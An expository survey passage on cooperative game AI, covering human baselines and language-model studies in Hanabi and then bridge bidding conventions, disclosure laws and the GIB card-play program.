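Comparing agents with human players is harder in Hanabi than in chess, where a rating summarizes a player's results against many opponents. Bard and colleagues wanted a human baseline in 2019 but used programs with human-style conventions instead. They cited the difficulty of finding players and collecting enough games before the players tired. They had also noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is no longer possible.

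Abandoned games can distort an average score in either direction. If a pair quits whenever it loses a card it needs for 25 points, averaging only its completed games will make it look almost perfect, while counting every abandoned game as zero will make it look terrible. Of 1,475 recent two-player games from hanab.live that Fukushima and colleagues could replay, 420, or about 28 percent, were never finished.

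The average also depends on which completed games a researcher keeps and how the researcher scores them. After removing games and moves by suspected bots, Fukushima and colleagues had 425 completed games, which averaged 18.5 points under the strict rule and 20.3 under the lenient one. The 101,096 two-player games used to train the proxies came from the same site and averaged 23.09 points. None of them has a score of zero, so either the collection contains no games that ended with a third lost life or those games kept their points.

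Fatigue matters because individual scores vary so much that a precise average requires many games. Scores in the 425 games had a standard deviation of 9.6 points under the strict rule. With that much variation, estimating an average to within one point, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 350 games. The 2021 experiment got six scored games from a session of roughly two hours, so 350 games would require nearly 60 sessions, or more if each person's games resembled one another. Online collections are larger, but a few people can account for much of the play. In the older collection of games with rule-based agents, two of the 228 participants made 53 percent of the human plays.

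People can also communicate in ways that the rules don't intend. Bard and colleagues mention eye movements, which can reveal which card a player is thinking about, and the time a partner takes to decide. A partner may infer from a long pause before a discard that the choice was difficult. Bridge has a law about such pauses, but researchers running a Hanabi experiment have to control for them themselves. Playing online removes eye contact but not timing, and researchers using the hanab.live records can't rule out that players were helped by chat messages or had seen the same shuffle before. A program that receives only the moves has less information than a person who also notices the pauses.

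Even perfect records would not give individual scores, because Hanabi scores the team as a whole. Siu and colleagues had no objective way to rate one player, so they had to rely on participants' ratings of their own experience. Those ratings correlated only weakly with scores, at about 0.21 across all the games.

The older collection shows how much the partner can change a person's results. People played with one of three rule-based agents, chosen at random. Outer gave informative hints without considering what the person would do with them, while Intentional chose hints to prompt a particular action. Full did the same and also looked for intentions behind the person's hints. Judged by literal information alone, people's plays were about equally risky with all three agents, but 34.4 percent of plays failed with Outer, compared with 17.6 percent with Intentional and 14.4 percent with Full.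 Outer was also the worst partner when Fukushima and colleagues compared games by the same people. Average scores under the strict rule ranged from 2.9 with Outer to 12.1 with Intentional, so a measurement of a person's skill in Hanabi has to specify the partner.

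## Language models and coding agents playing Hanabi

A language model can play Hanabi from a written description of the rules, without practice games, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the tests with human proxies. Its training data probably also includes writing about the game, including guides that players have posted online. Most of the agents in the earlier sections learned only by playing, so any conventions they shared with people were accidental.

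### Language models that choose each move

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, ICML 2026) compared 17 language models, mostly from 2025. In each game, separate copies of the same model filled all the seats. Every model played the same ten deals at each team size from two to five players, for a total of 40 games per model.

The researchers gave the models three levels of help, named after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories. Suppose a red hint points to a player's second card and not to the first. In the basic version, Watson, the prompt states that the second card is red. Sherlock adds a list of what every card could still be, which also rules out red for the first card. The Sherlock prompt also includes strategy advice and tells the model to estimate probabilities before it moves. In Mycroft, the model gets no such lists. It has to keep its own notes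 on what everyone knows, and it gets them back on its next turn.

Models that reason at length before answering generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25 even with the Watson prompt, while the others averaged less than 10. The best averages were about 15 to 18, including 18.0 for Grok-3-mini with three players and the Sherlock prompt. When keeping notes, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower than with the Sherlock prompt, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored about 3.7 points lower, so part of the difficulty was remembering what had happened.

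These scores aren't directly comparable with most of the earlier ones, because a team that lost its third life kept its points. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* makes this criticism and adds that the strongest results depended on software that worked out the possible cards. Even with these advantages, the models scored below the best trained agents and below experienced people, who score about 18 to 23 according to Ramesh and colleagues. The models are also more than a year old, so the study is a poor guide to what current models can do.

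To test whether different models could play together, Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini in teams of o4-minis, using the Mycroft prompt. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, and in five-player games the one stronger player raised the score by about 1.7 points. By contrast, teams of separately trained Hanabi agents had often failed completely. Ramesh and colleagues call the result preliminary because it comes from a single pair of models. It also doesn't show that the models understood each other's conventions. They may have hardly used any, and it is possible to score well without them, as Level 1 Off-Belief agents did when they averaged almost 21 points.

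The researchers trained a small model with four billion parameters to prefer moves that another language model had rated highly. This raised its average score with the Sherlock prompt from about 4.8 points to 12.3, roughly three points below o4-mini. The model also improved at a different cooperative game, in which ten players guess numbers that must add up to a hidden target. Its win rate in one test of that game rose from 61 percent to 73 percent.

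### Inferring the reason for a hint

*LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to explain hints during five-player games. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down what it thought the reason was. After the game, another language model graded how well these statements matched.

Game scores correlated more strongly with recipients' success at inferring the reason for a hint (0.76) than with hinters' success at predicting how it would be interpreted (0.58). Models were also consistently better at inferring reasons than at predicting interpretations. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, scored 87 out of 100 on the former and 68 on the latter.

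Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting the partner's interpretation. But a more capable model may be better at both explaining hints and playing cards, without one causing the other. Llama-3.3-70B scored almost as high as GPT-4.1 on both measures of understanding, yet its game score was only a quarter as high. The best game score in the study was 30 on a 100-point scale, or 7.5 out of 25, so even models that explained hints well played badly. A language model assigned the grades, so they also depend on its judgement.

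### Language models that write a Hanabi program

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues asked language models to write a program that plays Hanabi, instead of choosing each move themselves. They used coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files and running code. Each agent received the rules, a template for the program and a way to test the program by having copies of it play together. The agents had no internet access and couldn't see the source code of the game software.

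The agents had two hours to write a program that would play well with programs from other agents they couldn't meet. They could use the self-play score to find mistakes, but the instructions warned that the highest-scoring program might not be the best partner. Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions. The finished programs then played 1,024 games per pairing, without further help from the language model. A team that lost its third life scored zero.

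In a second version, the agents also received a guide to Level 1 of the H-group conventions, the most basic set, and were told that their partners would have it too. The researchers tested the programs with the Will-Hanabi bot, which members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow these conventions. The table gives average scores for three players. The trained network learned through ordinary self-play.

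| Player | With copies of itself | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 24.66 | 7.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, no guide | 20.23 | 11.94 |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, with guide | 22.50 | 22.72 |

The network played nearly perfectly with its own copies and averaged 24.59 with networks from other training runs, but it played badly with the bot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote programs that scored more than four points lower than the network in self-play but almost five points higher with the bot. The guide then raised the programs' score with the bot by nearly 11 points, and they played as well with the bot as with their own copies.

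The code shows how the programs used the guide. Under the H-group conventions, a hint can mean "play this card eventually" or "don't discard this card". The second meaning applies mainly to the chop, the oldest unhinted card in a hand, which its holder would normally discard next. When a hint points to the chop, one of GPT-6 Astra's two-player programs tracks both meanings and rules out possibilities as the game continues. If a hint seems to point to a red 3 before anyone has played the red 2, the program checks whether an earlier hint pointed to a card in its own hand that could be the red 2. If so, it plays that card first.

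The programs written without the guide also tried to interpret their partners' actions. One program, written by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, treats some hints as signs that a card is playable. It relies less on this interpretation after such a play loses a life, and stops using it after a second failure. It also predicts which card its partner will discard next and favours hints that would save an important card.

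### Two-player results and hybrid networks

The two-player tests also included human proxies. The third column of scores in this table shows results from games with the proxies, and the fourth shows results from games with the bot.

| Player | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | With human proxies | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play network with randomness bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
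| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no guide | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with guide | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no guide | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with guide | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid network, from Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Hybrid network, from Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

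The guide helped much more with the bot than with the proxies, and it lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score with the proxies by about a point. This is probably because the bot follows the same basic rules as the guide, while the proxies imitate people who also use more advanced techniques and don't all play alike. A high score with the bot therefore mostly shows that a program has followed the guide correctly. The proxies' scores aren't directly comparable to those in the previous section, because the proxies averaged 23.80 in self-play here, about a point more than before.

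Weaker models had trouble turning the guide into code. GPT-5.6 Luna's programs averaged 13.82 in self-play without the guide and 1.54 with it. The average for GPT-5.5's programs fell from 16.76 to 11.40.

Even the best programs scored well below the trained networks in self-play. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it's hard to write rules for everything a player can infer from a long series of moves, whereas a network can learn this over billions of turns. They therefore combined the two. Their hybrid method trains a network through self-play, but penalizes it for departing from the moves that a coding agent's program would make:

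L = L_SP + λ × L_CE

L_CE = −average of ln π(program's move | what the player has seen)

L_SP is the usual loss for improving the self-play score, π is the probability the network assigns to a move, and λ is 0.2. If the network assigns the program's move a probability of 50 percent, the weighted penalty is about 0.14. At 5 percent, it is about 0.60. The network can still depart from the program when another move is clearly better, but the penalty pushes it to keep the program's conventions.

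The hybrids nearly matched the best networks in self-play and scored highest with both the proxies and the bot. The hybrid based on GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 21.97 with the bot, more than the 21.05 the bot averages with a copy of itself. The hybrids' advantage over the programs didn't extend to larger teams. With five players, the same kind of hybrid averaged 20.03 with the bot, less than the 20.91 averaged by the programs it had learned from.

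### The finesse test

Chirra and colleagues also looked for simple finesses, in which a hint to one player prompts another to play a card with no hints on it. Over 1,000 three-player deals for each program, they counted how often a player gave the necessary hint when a finesse was possible, and how often the next two players then played the right cards.

| Player | Gave the hint | Completed the finesse |
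|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, no guide | 0.35% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra's programs, with guide | 43% | 32% |
| Hybrid network, from Astra's programs | 58.5% | 45% |
| Will-Hanabi bot | 56.5% | 48% |

Hu, Sokota and colleagues had needed a special search method to produce finesses from a strategy that rarely used them, whereas a coding agent could produce them after reading a guide. The guide probably covers the tactic, though, because the bot follows the same Level 1 conventions and also makes finesses. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can turn written advice into working code. It is weak evidence that the model can work out a finesse for itself, and its programs never completed one without the guide.

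### Where language models fail to coordinate

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* reports much less favourable results, mostly with older models. Two of its researchers also co-wrote the coding-agent paper. They used nine small games that each isolate one difficulty. Some models chose every move themselves, and others wrote a program to play, in one attempt and without testing it.

One of the games was the cat-and-dog game from Off-Belief Learning, in which Alice can signal with a light or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Playing Alice, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer one code over the other, but decided that switching the light on should mean "cat". Playing Bob, GPT-5.2 called the opposite code "the natural convention" and guessed "dog". Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it did well with copies of itself and badly with other models.

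Some models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy, although this should have made the task easier. Without that information, GPT-5.2 paid to show Bob the pet about 75 percent of the time. With it, GPT-5.2 did so about 5 percent of the time and otherwise turned on the light whichever pet it saw, so Bob could learn nothing about the pet from the light.

More capable models weren't reliably better. The small Qwen3-14B nearly always chose the safe option, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light for both animals. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average from 3.23 points to 0.86, because it more often acted as if it shared a convention with its partner. But more reasoning helped Claude Opus 5, which chose the safe option 74 percent of the time with high reasoning effort and never with low effort.

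The same problem appeared in the study's small version of Hanabi. Models choosing their own moves fell well short of the 7.7 points out of 9 that a trained network had scored. In a common type of failure, one player gave a hint without following the Good Touch Principle, a human convention that hints should point only to cards the team will eventually play, and the player receiving the hint assumed that it followed the convention.

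The researchers also gave the models a short instruction to avoid any signal or division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. In the cat-and-dog game, every pair of models tested with the instruction took the safe option and scored 5. But the instruction made models too cautious in a game with ten rounds, where they had time to learn each other's signals. Grok 4.1 Fast's average there fell from 95.8 to the safe score of 50. The instruction didn't help in small Hanabi.

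The two papers disagree partly because they tested different models and gave them different opportunities to revise their work. Chirra and colleagues measured the effect of revision in two-player Hanabi. GPT-5.6 Luna's cross-play score between separate runs was 6.98 when it wrote a program in one attempt and 13.19 when it could test and improve the program. GPT-6 Astra's score rose only from 18.91 to 19.43. The strongest model's higher score therefore came mostly from the model itself rather than from revision. Newer models can still have trouble when they choose each move instead of writing a program. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, took the safe option in the cat-and-dog game only 6 to 11 percent of the time.

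### Inferred intentions or shared texts

The coding agents may have succeeded because language models can infer what an unfamiliar partner probably means. Another possible explanation is that the models were trained on the same texts, which human players have also read, so they already share many conventions with each other and with those players. A network trained without any text about Hanabi would lack this advantage.

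The models in the coding-agent study knew the H-group conventions. Chirra and colleagues asked four of them 12 questions about Level 1, and the models earned 83 to 89 percent of the available points. They were worse at applying the rules, scoring 42 to 75 percent on worked examples. Remembered conventions might therefore explain why GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, even without the guide, played much better with the bot than trained networks did.

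Literal play might also explain this. A program that gives useful facts and avoids risky inferences should be easier to play with than a network that uses private conventions. A level 1 Off-Belief agent would have been a good comparison, because it uses only literal information and was not trained on text. The researchers tested only levels 4 and 6, which have their own conventions.

The guide probably helped so much, even though the models seemed to know most of its contents already, because it came with an assurance that their partners would use the same rules. Without that assurance, a finesse is a bad gamble. The Good Touch failures in small Hanabi show what can happen when only one player assumes a convention.

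Shared texts can also help models coordinate without specific knowledge of a game. In one of the nine small games, the first player holds card 1 or 2 and can signal with A or C, or choose B for a safe 8 points. Using A for 1 and C for 2 is worth 10, and so is the reverse. A learning agent has no reason to prefer either code, but programs written by different language models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them followed alphabetical order. In another version, only the reverse code always earns 10. Some programs still followed the alphabet while others chose the better code, and programs by different models averaged 6.48, less than the safe 8.

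A game called Hint-Guess provides better evidence of inference. One player shows a card from their own hand to indicate a card in their partner's hand. Sometimes the best hint has nothing in common with the target, so the partner has to consider why the player didn't show a more obvious card. Four language models from different companies nearly always chose the hints that people would choose, and their partners usually understood them. However, the test included only 12 games for each model in each situation, and the models may have learned this style of reasoning from human writing.

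The coding agents' results in other games are also evidence against simple memorization. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, but its programs from separate runs cooperated better than any of the trained agents in the comparison. Coding agents also did well in two new kitchens. In a kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe, a program by Claude Fable 5.1 considered 17 explanations of its partner's movements and updated their probabilities after each delivery. The program was inferring what its partner meant, although the model had written the list of explanations in advance.

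In Hanabi, the evidence suggests that shared written conventions are the main reason for the high scores with the bot. The guide accounts for most of the improvement over trained networks and all of the completed finesses. A clearer test would give coding agents invented conventions that no model could have read, or pair models trained on different texts. Chirra and colleagues point out that people cooperating with strangers also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean. So a program that has learned human conventions from a guide could still be a good partner for people who use them, but the researchers tested their Hanabi programs only with other programs.

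## How bridge partners communicate through bidding

A bridge bid formally names only a number of tricks and a trump suit, but players need to know much more than that about their partner's cards. Partners therefore usually agree on what their bids mean before they play, and often write the agreement down.

### The cost of a bid

There are about 635 billion possible hands of 13 cards, so identifying one takes about 39 bits, or the answers to about 39 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. A partner can rule out every hand containing a card they hold, which leaves about 8.1 billion hands, or 33 bits.

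To convey this, players have 38 calls: 35 bids, pass, double (which raises the stakes) and redouble (which raises them again after a double). The bids run from one club to seven no trumps, and at each level clubs rank lowest, followed by diamonds, hearts, spades and no trumps. Each bid rules out all the bids below it for the rest of the auction.

Muller's *How Many Auctions Are There?* still puts the number of possible auctions at about 1.29 × 10⁴⁷, compared with 5.36 × 10²⁸ possible deals. An auction can either skip a given bid or reach it through one of 21 sequences of passes, doubles and redoubles, so adding one more bid to the list of available bids multiplies the total by 22.

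If all four players cooperated, they could use these auctions to reveal every card. Berlekamp (1976) published a method that does this and always ends in a contract of six diamonds. Kersey's *Perfect Bidding* gives a similar scheme, which assigns cards to bids in order from the ace of spades down to the two of clubs. One club stands for the ace of spades, one diamond for the king and queen, one heart for the jack and ten, and so on. A player with the ace, king, queen, ten and seven of spades opens one diamond, which shows that they hold the top three spades but not both the jack and ten. Passes, doubles and redoubles then reveal who has those two cards.

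Real partners can't bid this way, because their opponents won't help and because the last bid becomes the contract. A bid of six diamonds, for example, commits the partners to winning 12 tricks if it is the last. Suppose the opponents always pass and the partners want to stop at three no trumps or lower. They have 15 bids available, which can form 2¹⁵ − 1 ascending sequences. Either partner can open, and everyone might pass, so there are 65,535 possible auctions. The two players therefore share a total of about 16 bits of information, about half of what it would take to describe one of their hands.

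Partners sort hands into broad groups and ask only about the features most likely to affect the contract. They measure strength in points. An ace is worth 4 points, and the king, queen and jack are worth 3, 2 and 1. In one common system, an opening bid of one no trump shows 15 to 17 points and a balanced hand (one without a very short suit). About 5 percent of hands qualify. Mackinnon (2011), in *Controlling Uncertainty*, applies the standard formula from information theory, by which a bid with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits. By this formula, the one no trump bid conveys roughly 4.4 bits.

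Rare bids convey more information, but high bids leave less room for later ones. If a player answers one club with two diamonds instead of one diamond, this uses up five more bids. The partners could later have used or skipped each of these, so they have only 1/32 as many ways to continue. Mackinnon quotes the resulting rule that higher calls should be more specific and less frequent.

### An auction with both hands shown

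A natural bid suggests the suit it names, and an artificial bid shows or asks about something else. Under the American Contract Bridge League's *Convention Charts* (ACBL, 2025), an opening bid of one spade is natural if it shows at least four spades. Bridge players usually use the word "convention" only for artificial bids. In the sense used for Hanabi, natural bids are conventions too, since the rules don't require a player who bids one spade to hold any spades.

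One of the best-known artificial bids is Stayman, named after Sam Stayman, who published it in 1945. After a partner opens one no trump, a bid of two clubs asks whether they have four cards in hearts or spades, the "major" suits. It has nothing to do with clubs. In this example, North and South use it with these cards:

| | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | A Q 7 4 | A K 8 5 | 6 2 | K 9 3 | 16 |
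| **South** | K J 8 3 | 7 2 | 8 5 4 | A Q J 4 | 11 |

Partners with about 25 points between them generally try for game, the level at which the large bonuses begin. Game is three no trumps, four of a major suit, or five of clubs or diamonds. If together they have eight cards in a major suit, they usually prefer it as trumps. North opens, and East and West pass throughout.

| Call | What the other partner learns |
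|---|---|
| **North: one no trump** | South learns that North is balanced with 15 to 17 points. The partners have 26 to 28 together, enough for game. |
| **South: two clubs** | North learns that South has four cards in at least one major suit and some strength, but not which suit. |
| **North: two hearts** | South learns that North has four hearts. That makes only six together, and North could still have four spades too. |
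| **South: three no trumps** | North learns that South has enough for game and doesn't have four hearts. South's major suit must be spades. |
| **North: four spades** | South learns that North also has four spades, and passes. |

South never bids spades, but North works out that South has them because South asked about the major suits and then showed no interest in hearts.

The detour matters here because neither partner can stop the opponents' diamonds. Suppose East has seven diamonds including the ace, king and jack, and West's only diamond is the queen. Against three no trumps, East leads diamonds and wins the first seven tricks, so the contract fails by three. With spades as trumps, North can trump the third diamond and should take 11 tricks. On the lower of the game's two scales of bonuses and penalties, North-South would then score 450 points instead of losing 150, a difference worth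 12 IMPs in a team match.

### When an opponent bids

If East bids three diamonds immediately after one no trump, South can no longer bid two clubs and still doesn't know whether North has spades. In many partnerships, a bid of three spades would promise five spades, and three no trumps would lead to the contract that fails.

South can bid four diamonds, the opponent's suit, which many pairs use as a substitute for Stayman. This works on this deal. North bids four hearts, South bids four spades, and North passes. But if North had no four-card major, the partners would already be past three no trumps and would have to find a contract at the four level or higher.

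After one no trump, the partners have ten bids left up to three no trumps, and can combine them in 1,024 ways, counting an immediate pass. If an opponent then bids three diamonds, they have three bids left and eight combinations. The loss is slightly smaller than this because South can now double, or can pass and leave North another turn.

East doesn't expect to win nine tricks. If North and South double and East wins tricks only with the seven diamonds, the penalty is 300 points, less than the 450 that North and South would score in four spades. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) describes three uses of a bid: it can convey information, restrict what other players can bid, and become the contract.

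Partners can also run out of bidding space even when the opponents don't interfere. In the Blackwood convention, a player asks about high cards before trying for 12 or 13 tricks. *Quantum bidding in Bridge* (Muhammad, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2014) describes a version where a bid of four no trumps asks about five "key cards", the four aces and the king of trumps.

| Reply | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **Five clubs** | 0 or 3 key cards |
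| **Five diamonds** | 1 or 4 key cards |
| **Five hearts** | 2 or 5 key cards, without the queen of trumps |
| **Five spades** | 2 or 5 key cards, with the queen of trumps |

When diamonds are trumps, the partners may want to stop at five diamonds if they hold too few key cards. Only two replies allow that, so a player with 0, 1, 3 or 4 key cards can send only one bit, and the asker can't also find out about the queen of diamonds.

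Muhammad and colleagues estimated that the asker needs to know about the key cards 75 percent of the time and about the queen the other 25 percent. Under the best ordinary code, the answering partner always reports the key cards. The asker can guess the queen correctly about 55 percent of the time, so the probability of getting the needed answer is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.8875. The researchers showed that partners could raise this to 0.8953 by each measuring one of a pair of entangled particles, and they demonstrated the effect with photons. The gain is less than one percentage point, which suggests that the ordinary code leaves little room for improvement in this situation.

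### Complete bidding systems

A bidding system assigns meanings to opening bids, replies and many of the sequences that follow. Standard American is common in North America and online, and Acol, which players in London developed in the 1930s, is standard in Britain. Precision belongs to a family of systems that use one club as an artificial bid for any strong hand. These are typical meanings for three opening bids:

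| Opening bid | Standard American | Acol | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One club** | 3 or more clubs | 4 or more clubs | 16 or more points, any suits |
| **One spade** | 5 or more spades | 4 or more spades | 5 or more spades, at most 15 points |
| **One no trump** | Balanced, 15–17 points | Balanced, 12–14 points | Balanced, 13–15 points |

Precision leaves strong hands the most room because their auctions start with one club, the lowest bid. It also limits the strength of the other opening bids, which helps the partner judge how high to bid. But one club doesn't show a suit, so an opponent who bids high straight away can leave the partners knowing very little about each other's hands.

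Partners can use any of these systems, but both have to use the same one. Suppose North opens one no trump on 12 points using Acol, and South has 11 and assumes Standard American. South bids game, expecting at least 26 points between them, but they have only 23. Hanabi agents from separate training runs fail in the same way when they misread each other's hints.

No bidding system is known to be best. Tommy Gullberg, an expert player whom Muhammad and colleagues consulted, told them that professionals use many different systems, each with strengths and weaknesses. Some partnerships have hundreds of pages of notes, according to Lockhart and colleagues. The Standard American Yellow Card, which the ACBL devised in the 1980s, is one of the simpler systems and is now popular with people who play together casually online.

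### Disclosure and restricted conventions

The opponents are entitled to know what a partnership's bids mean. Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge (*Partnership Understandings* in the copy from the Polish federation PZBS) requires every partnership to disclose its agreements, including habits the partners have learned from experience as well as anything they have discussed. When an opponent asks about a bid, the bidder's partner must explain everything they know from agreement or experience, but needn't explain inferences based only on general bridge knowledge. If an incomplete explanation harms the opponents, the tournament director can adjust the score.

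Law 40 also bars players from using aids to memory, calculation or technique during the auction, unless the organizers allow them. Muhammad and colleagues argued that their quantum method was within the rules, but a director might well count a photon detector as an aid.

A player may legally bluff by departing from the announced system, as long as their partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. If the player does this repeatedly, the partner will come to expect it, and the habit becomes an agreement that the pair must disclose. *Law 73* (2024) likewise allows a deceptive bid only if no concealed understanding between the partners protects it.

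Disclosing a code doesn't always make it legal. The ACBL bans encrypted signals in card play, whose meaning depends on information that the defenders have and the declarer lacks. Suppose the auction has shown exactly how many hearts the declarer has. Each defender can then work out how many their partner has by counting the hearts in the dummy and in their own hand. They might agree that the defender with more hearts signals in the normal way and the other reverses the signals. The declarer doesn't know who has more hearts, so can't read the signals even if the defenders explain the whole method.

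Organizers also restrict methods that are hard to prepare for. The ACBL's most permissive chart still bans systems in which an opening pass can show a stronger hand than an opening bid with the same number of cards in each suit. It allows some other unusual opening bids only if the pair warns its opponents beforehand and gives each of them a written defence. At the 2022 world championships, the WBF barred "highly unusual" systems from the early rounds of its two main events, the Bermuda Bowl and the Venice Cup, but allowed them in the knockout rounds if pairs submitted extra system cards.

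### What the rules demand of a program

Neural networks can invent a bidding system by playing with copies of themselves, but the system exists only as numbers inside the network. Before entering the network in an ordinary tournament, its developers would need to describe the system in a form opponents can read. They could deal a million hands, record which ones the network opens with one heart, and summarize the pattern. But the summary might omit unusual hands, while a partner running the same network would have the full rule. Under Law 40, that extra knowledge looks like an undisclosed agreement. The exemption for general bridge knowledge wouldn't help much, because nobody else would know the newly invented system.

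Bluffing raises a similar problem. A person can surprise their partner with a bluff, but two copies of a program could predict each other's bluffs unless the choice to bluff depended on a random number that the bidder kept from its partner. Hanabi partners can share random numbers freely, as the Bayesian Action Decoder did in training, but a bridge pair that used shared random numbers to change what its bids meant would have a secret key that its opponents lacked.

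The program would also have to keep its bidding system fixed. Law 40 requires a bid to mean the same thing whichever partner makes it, although their judgement may differ. The ACBL doesn't let pairs vary their system during a session without the director's permission, so a network that kept learning from each deal could break the rule by accident. Opponents disclose their systems too, so a good program should be able to use that information.

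Much of the research on learned bidding ignores these requirements. Lockhart and colleagues left out the disclosure rules and system restrictions, as earlier researchers had, although they kept their agents close to the Yellow Card system, which complies with both. They warn that agents trained without reference to human bidding might gain points by using conventions that WBridge5, the usual test opponent, misinterprets. Those gains would be illegal in a real match. A high score against WBridge5 is therefore weaker evidence of good bidding when the program has no access to the meanings of the bids.

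### Agreement and inference in the two games

Hanabi's rules require hints to be true, so a hint gives a partner definite information even if the two have agreed on nothing beforehand. Level 1 Off-Belief agents played well using only such information. A bridge bid guarantees nothing about the bidder's cards, and without an agreement a partner learns little beyond how many tricks the bidder is willing to attempt. This is one reason bridge players rely heavily on prior agreements.

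Partners still have to make inferences at the table. *Pragmatic reasoning in bridge* (Gambäck, Rayner and Pell, 1993) treats a bidding system as the literal meaning of an artificial language, which players use to do many of the things people do in ordinary speech. The paper attributes the weakness of earlier bridge programs partly to a failure to reason explicitly about what players know and plan. North's conclusion about South's spades is a simple example of inference, though experienced pairs would know the sequence by heart. No set of notes can cover all 10⁴⁷ auctions, and inference matters more when an opponent makes an awkward bid that the partners have never discussed.

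Hanabi also has written agreements, such as the H-group conventions, which specify how to read a finesse much as bridge notes specify how to answer two clubs. But Hanabi players can begin with literal hints and add conventions as they go, whereas bridge partners need at least a basic system before the first bid. Bridge partners also have to consider their opponents, who learn as much from a precise bid as the bidder's partner does and can use the information to choose their own bids and later to decide which cards to play.

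## Bridge programs from GIB to the computer championships

Around 1990, bridge programs were so weak that Zia Mahmood, one of the world's best players, offered £1 million for one that could beat him. Accounts of the offer differ. According to Tech Monitor, Mahmood put up his own money, and the program had to beat him and his partner. Gross (2017), in her Spectator column *Bridge*, describes a bet that computers would never beat a team of his choosing. She dates the bet to about 1992, but it was probably older, because the games programmer David Levy published "The million pound bridge program" in 1989.

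Gross writes that Mahmood withdrew the bet after four years because programs were improving faster than people had expected. But Bob Hamman, who had won the world team championship seven times, said in 1994 that programs "would have to improve to be hopeless." On either dating, Mahmood withdrew the bet before 1998, when Matthew Ginsberg of the University of Oregon introduced the much stronger program GIB.

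### How GIB chose a card

Earlier programs mostly tried to recognize situations that called for a standard human technique. In the main paper on his program, *GIB* (2001), Ginsberg describes a different approach, which Levy had suggested in 1989:

1. Deal the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and the cards played so far.
2. For each card the program could play, use double-dummy analysis to find the result in each of these deals.
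3. Play the card with the best average result.

GIB plays the card m with the highest value of Σ w(d) × s(m, d), where s(m, d) is the double-dummy score after playing m in deal d and w(d) is that deal's weight.

GIB checks that a deal fits the bidding by testing whether its own bidding rules would have produced the same bids with those cards. It also weights deals according to what the opponents have played. Suppose West has a 1/2 chance of holding a certain king and, if holding it, would play it at once 80 percent of the time. If West plays a low card instead, the probability that West has the king falls to 1/6, so GIB gives less weight to deals in which West has it.

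GIB usually sampled 50 deals, so it had to solve them very quickly. Its solver ignored differences between low cards that could not affect the result, and could therefore reuse the answer to one position for every other position that differed only in those cards. This cut the time to solve a full deal to about a second on the computers of the day. All the competitive bridge programs soon switched to similar methods.

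### GIB against people

Ginsberg tested GIB on Bridge Master, a commercial set of 180 declarer-play problems. GIB solved 100, compared with 33 for an older version of Bridge Baron, a leading program at the time. GIB also found a way to win an ending that Ginsberg says nobody had described in the bridge literature.

These results earned GIB an invitation to the par contest at the 1998 world championships in Lille, where about 35 leading players tackled 12 very hard problems. Robson (1998) explains in *Last chance* that competitors sat at a computer, saw the bidding and the declarer's two hands, and had to find the best line of play. GIB led at halfway and finished 12th. Robson, who came eighth, reports Ginsberg's claim that this was the human race's last chance to beat a computer.

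The contest was a fair test of difficult declarer play, but it didn't involve bidding, defence or a partner. Evidence about GIB's overall strength was less impressive. It lost a 14-deal match to Mahmood and Michael Rosenberg, the winner of the par contest, by only 6.4 IMPs, but 14 deals are too few to show much. Ginsberg gives the standard deviation for one deal as 5.5 IMPs, or about 21 IMPs over 14 deals. By his estimates, an expert's expected margin over an average club player is also about 21 IMPs over 14 deals. Early versions of GIB played thousands of deals against people on the website OKbridge, where they ranked about average.

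### How averaging can choose the wrong card

*Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) identified two flaws, strategy fusion and non-locality, in how programs search for good card play in bridge. Both affect GIB's original method.

Strategy fusion happens because the program solves each sampled deal separately, as if the declarer could see all the cards. It can therefore plan different plays for deals that the declarer can't tell apart. In this example, adapted from one of Ginsberg's, the declarer can make the contract by guessing correctly which opponent has the queen of spades. Another plan, in a different suit, works 90 percent of the time, wherever the queen is.

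| Play | Success if West has the queen | Success if East has the queen | Average in the sample | Real chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play West for the queen now** | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| **Play East for the queen now** | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
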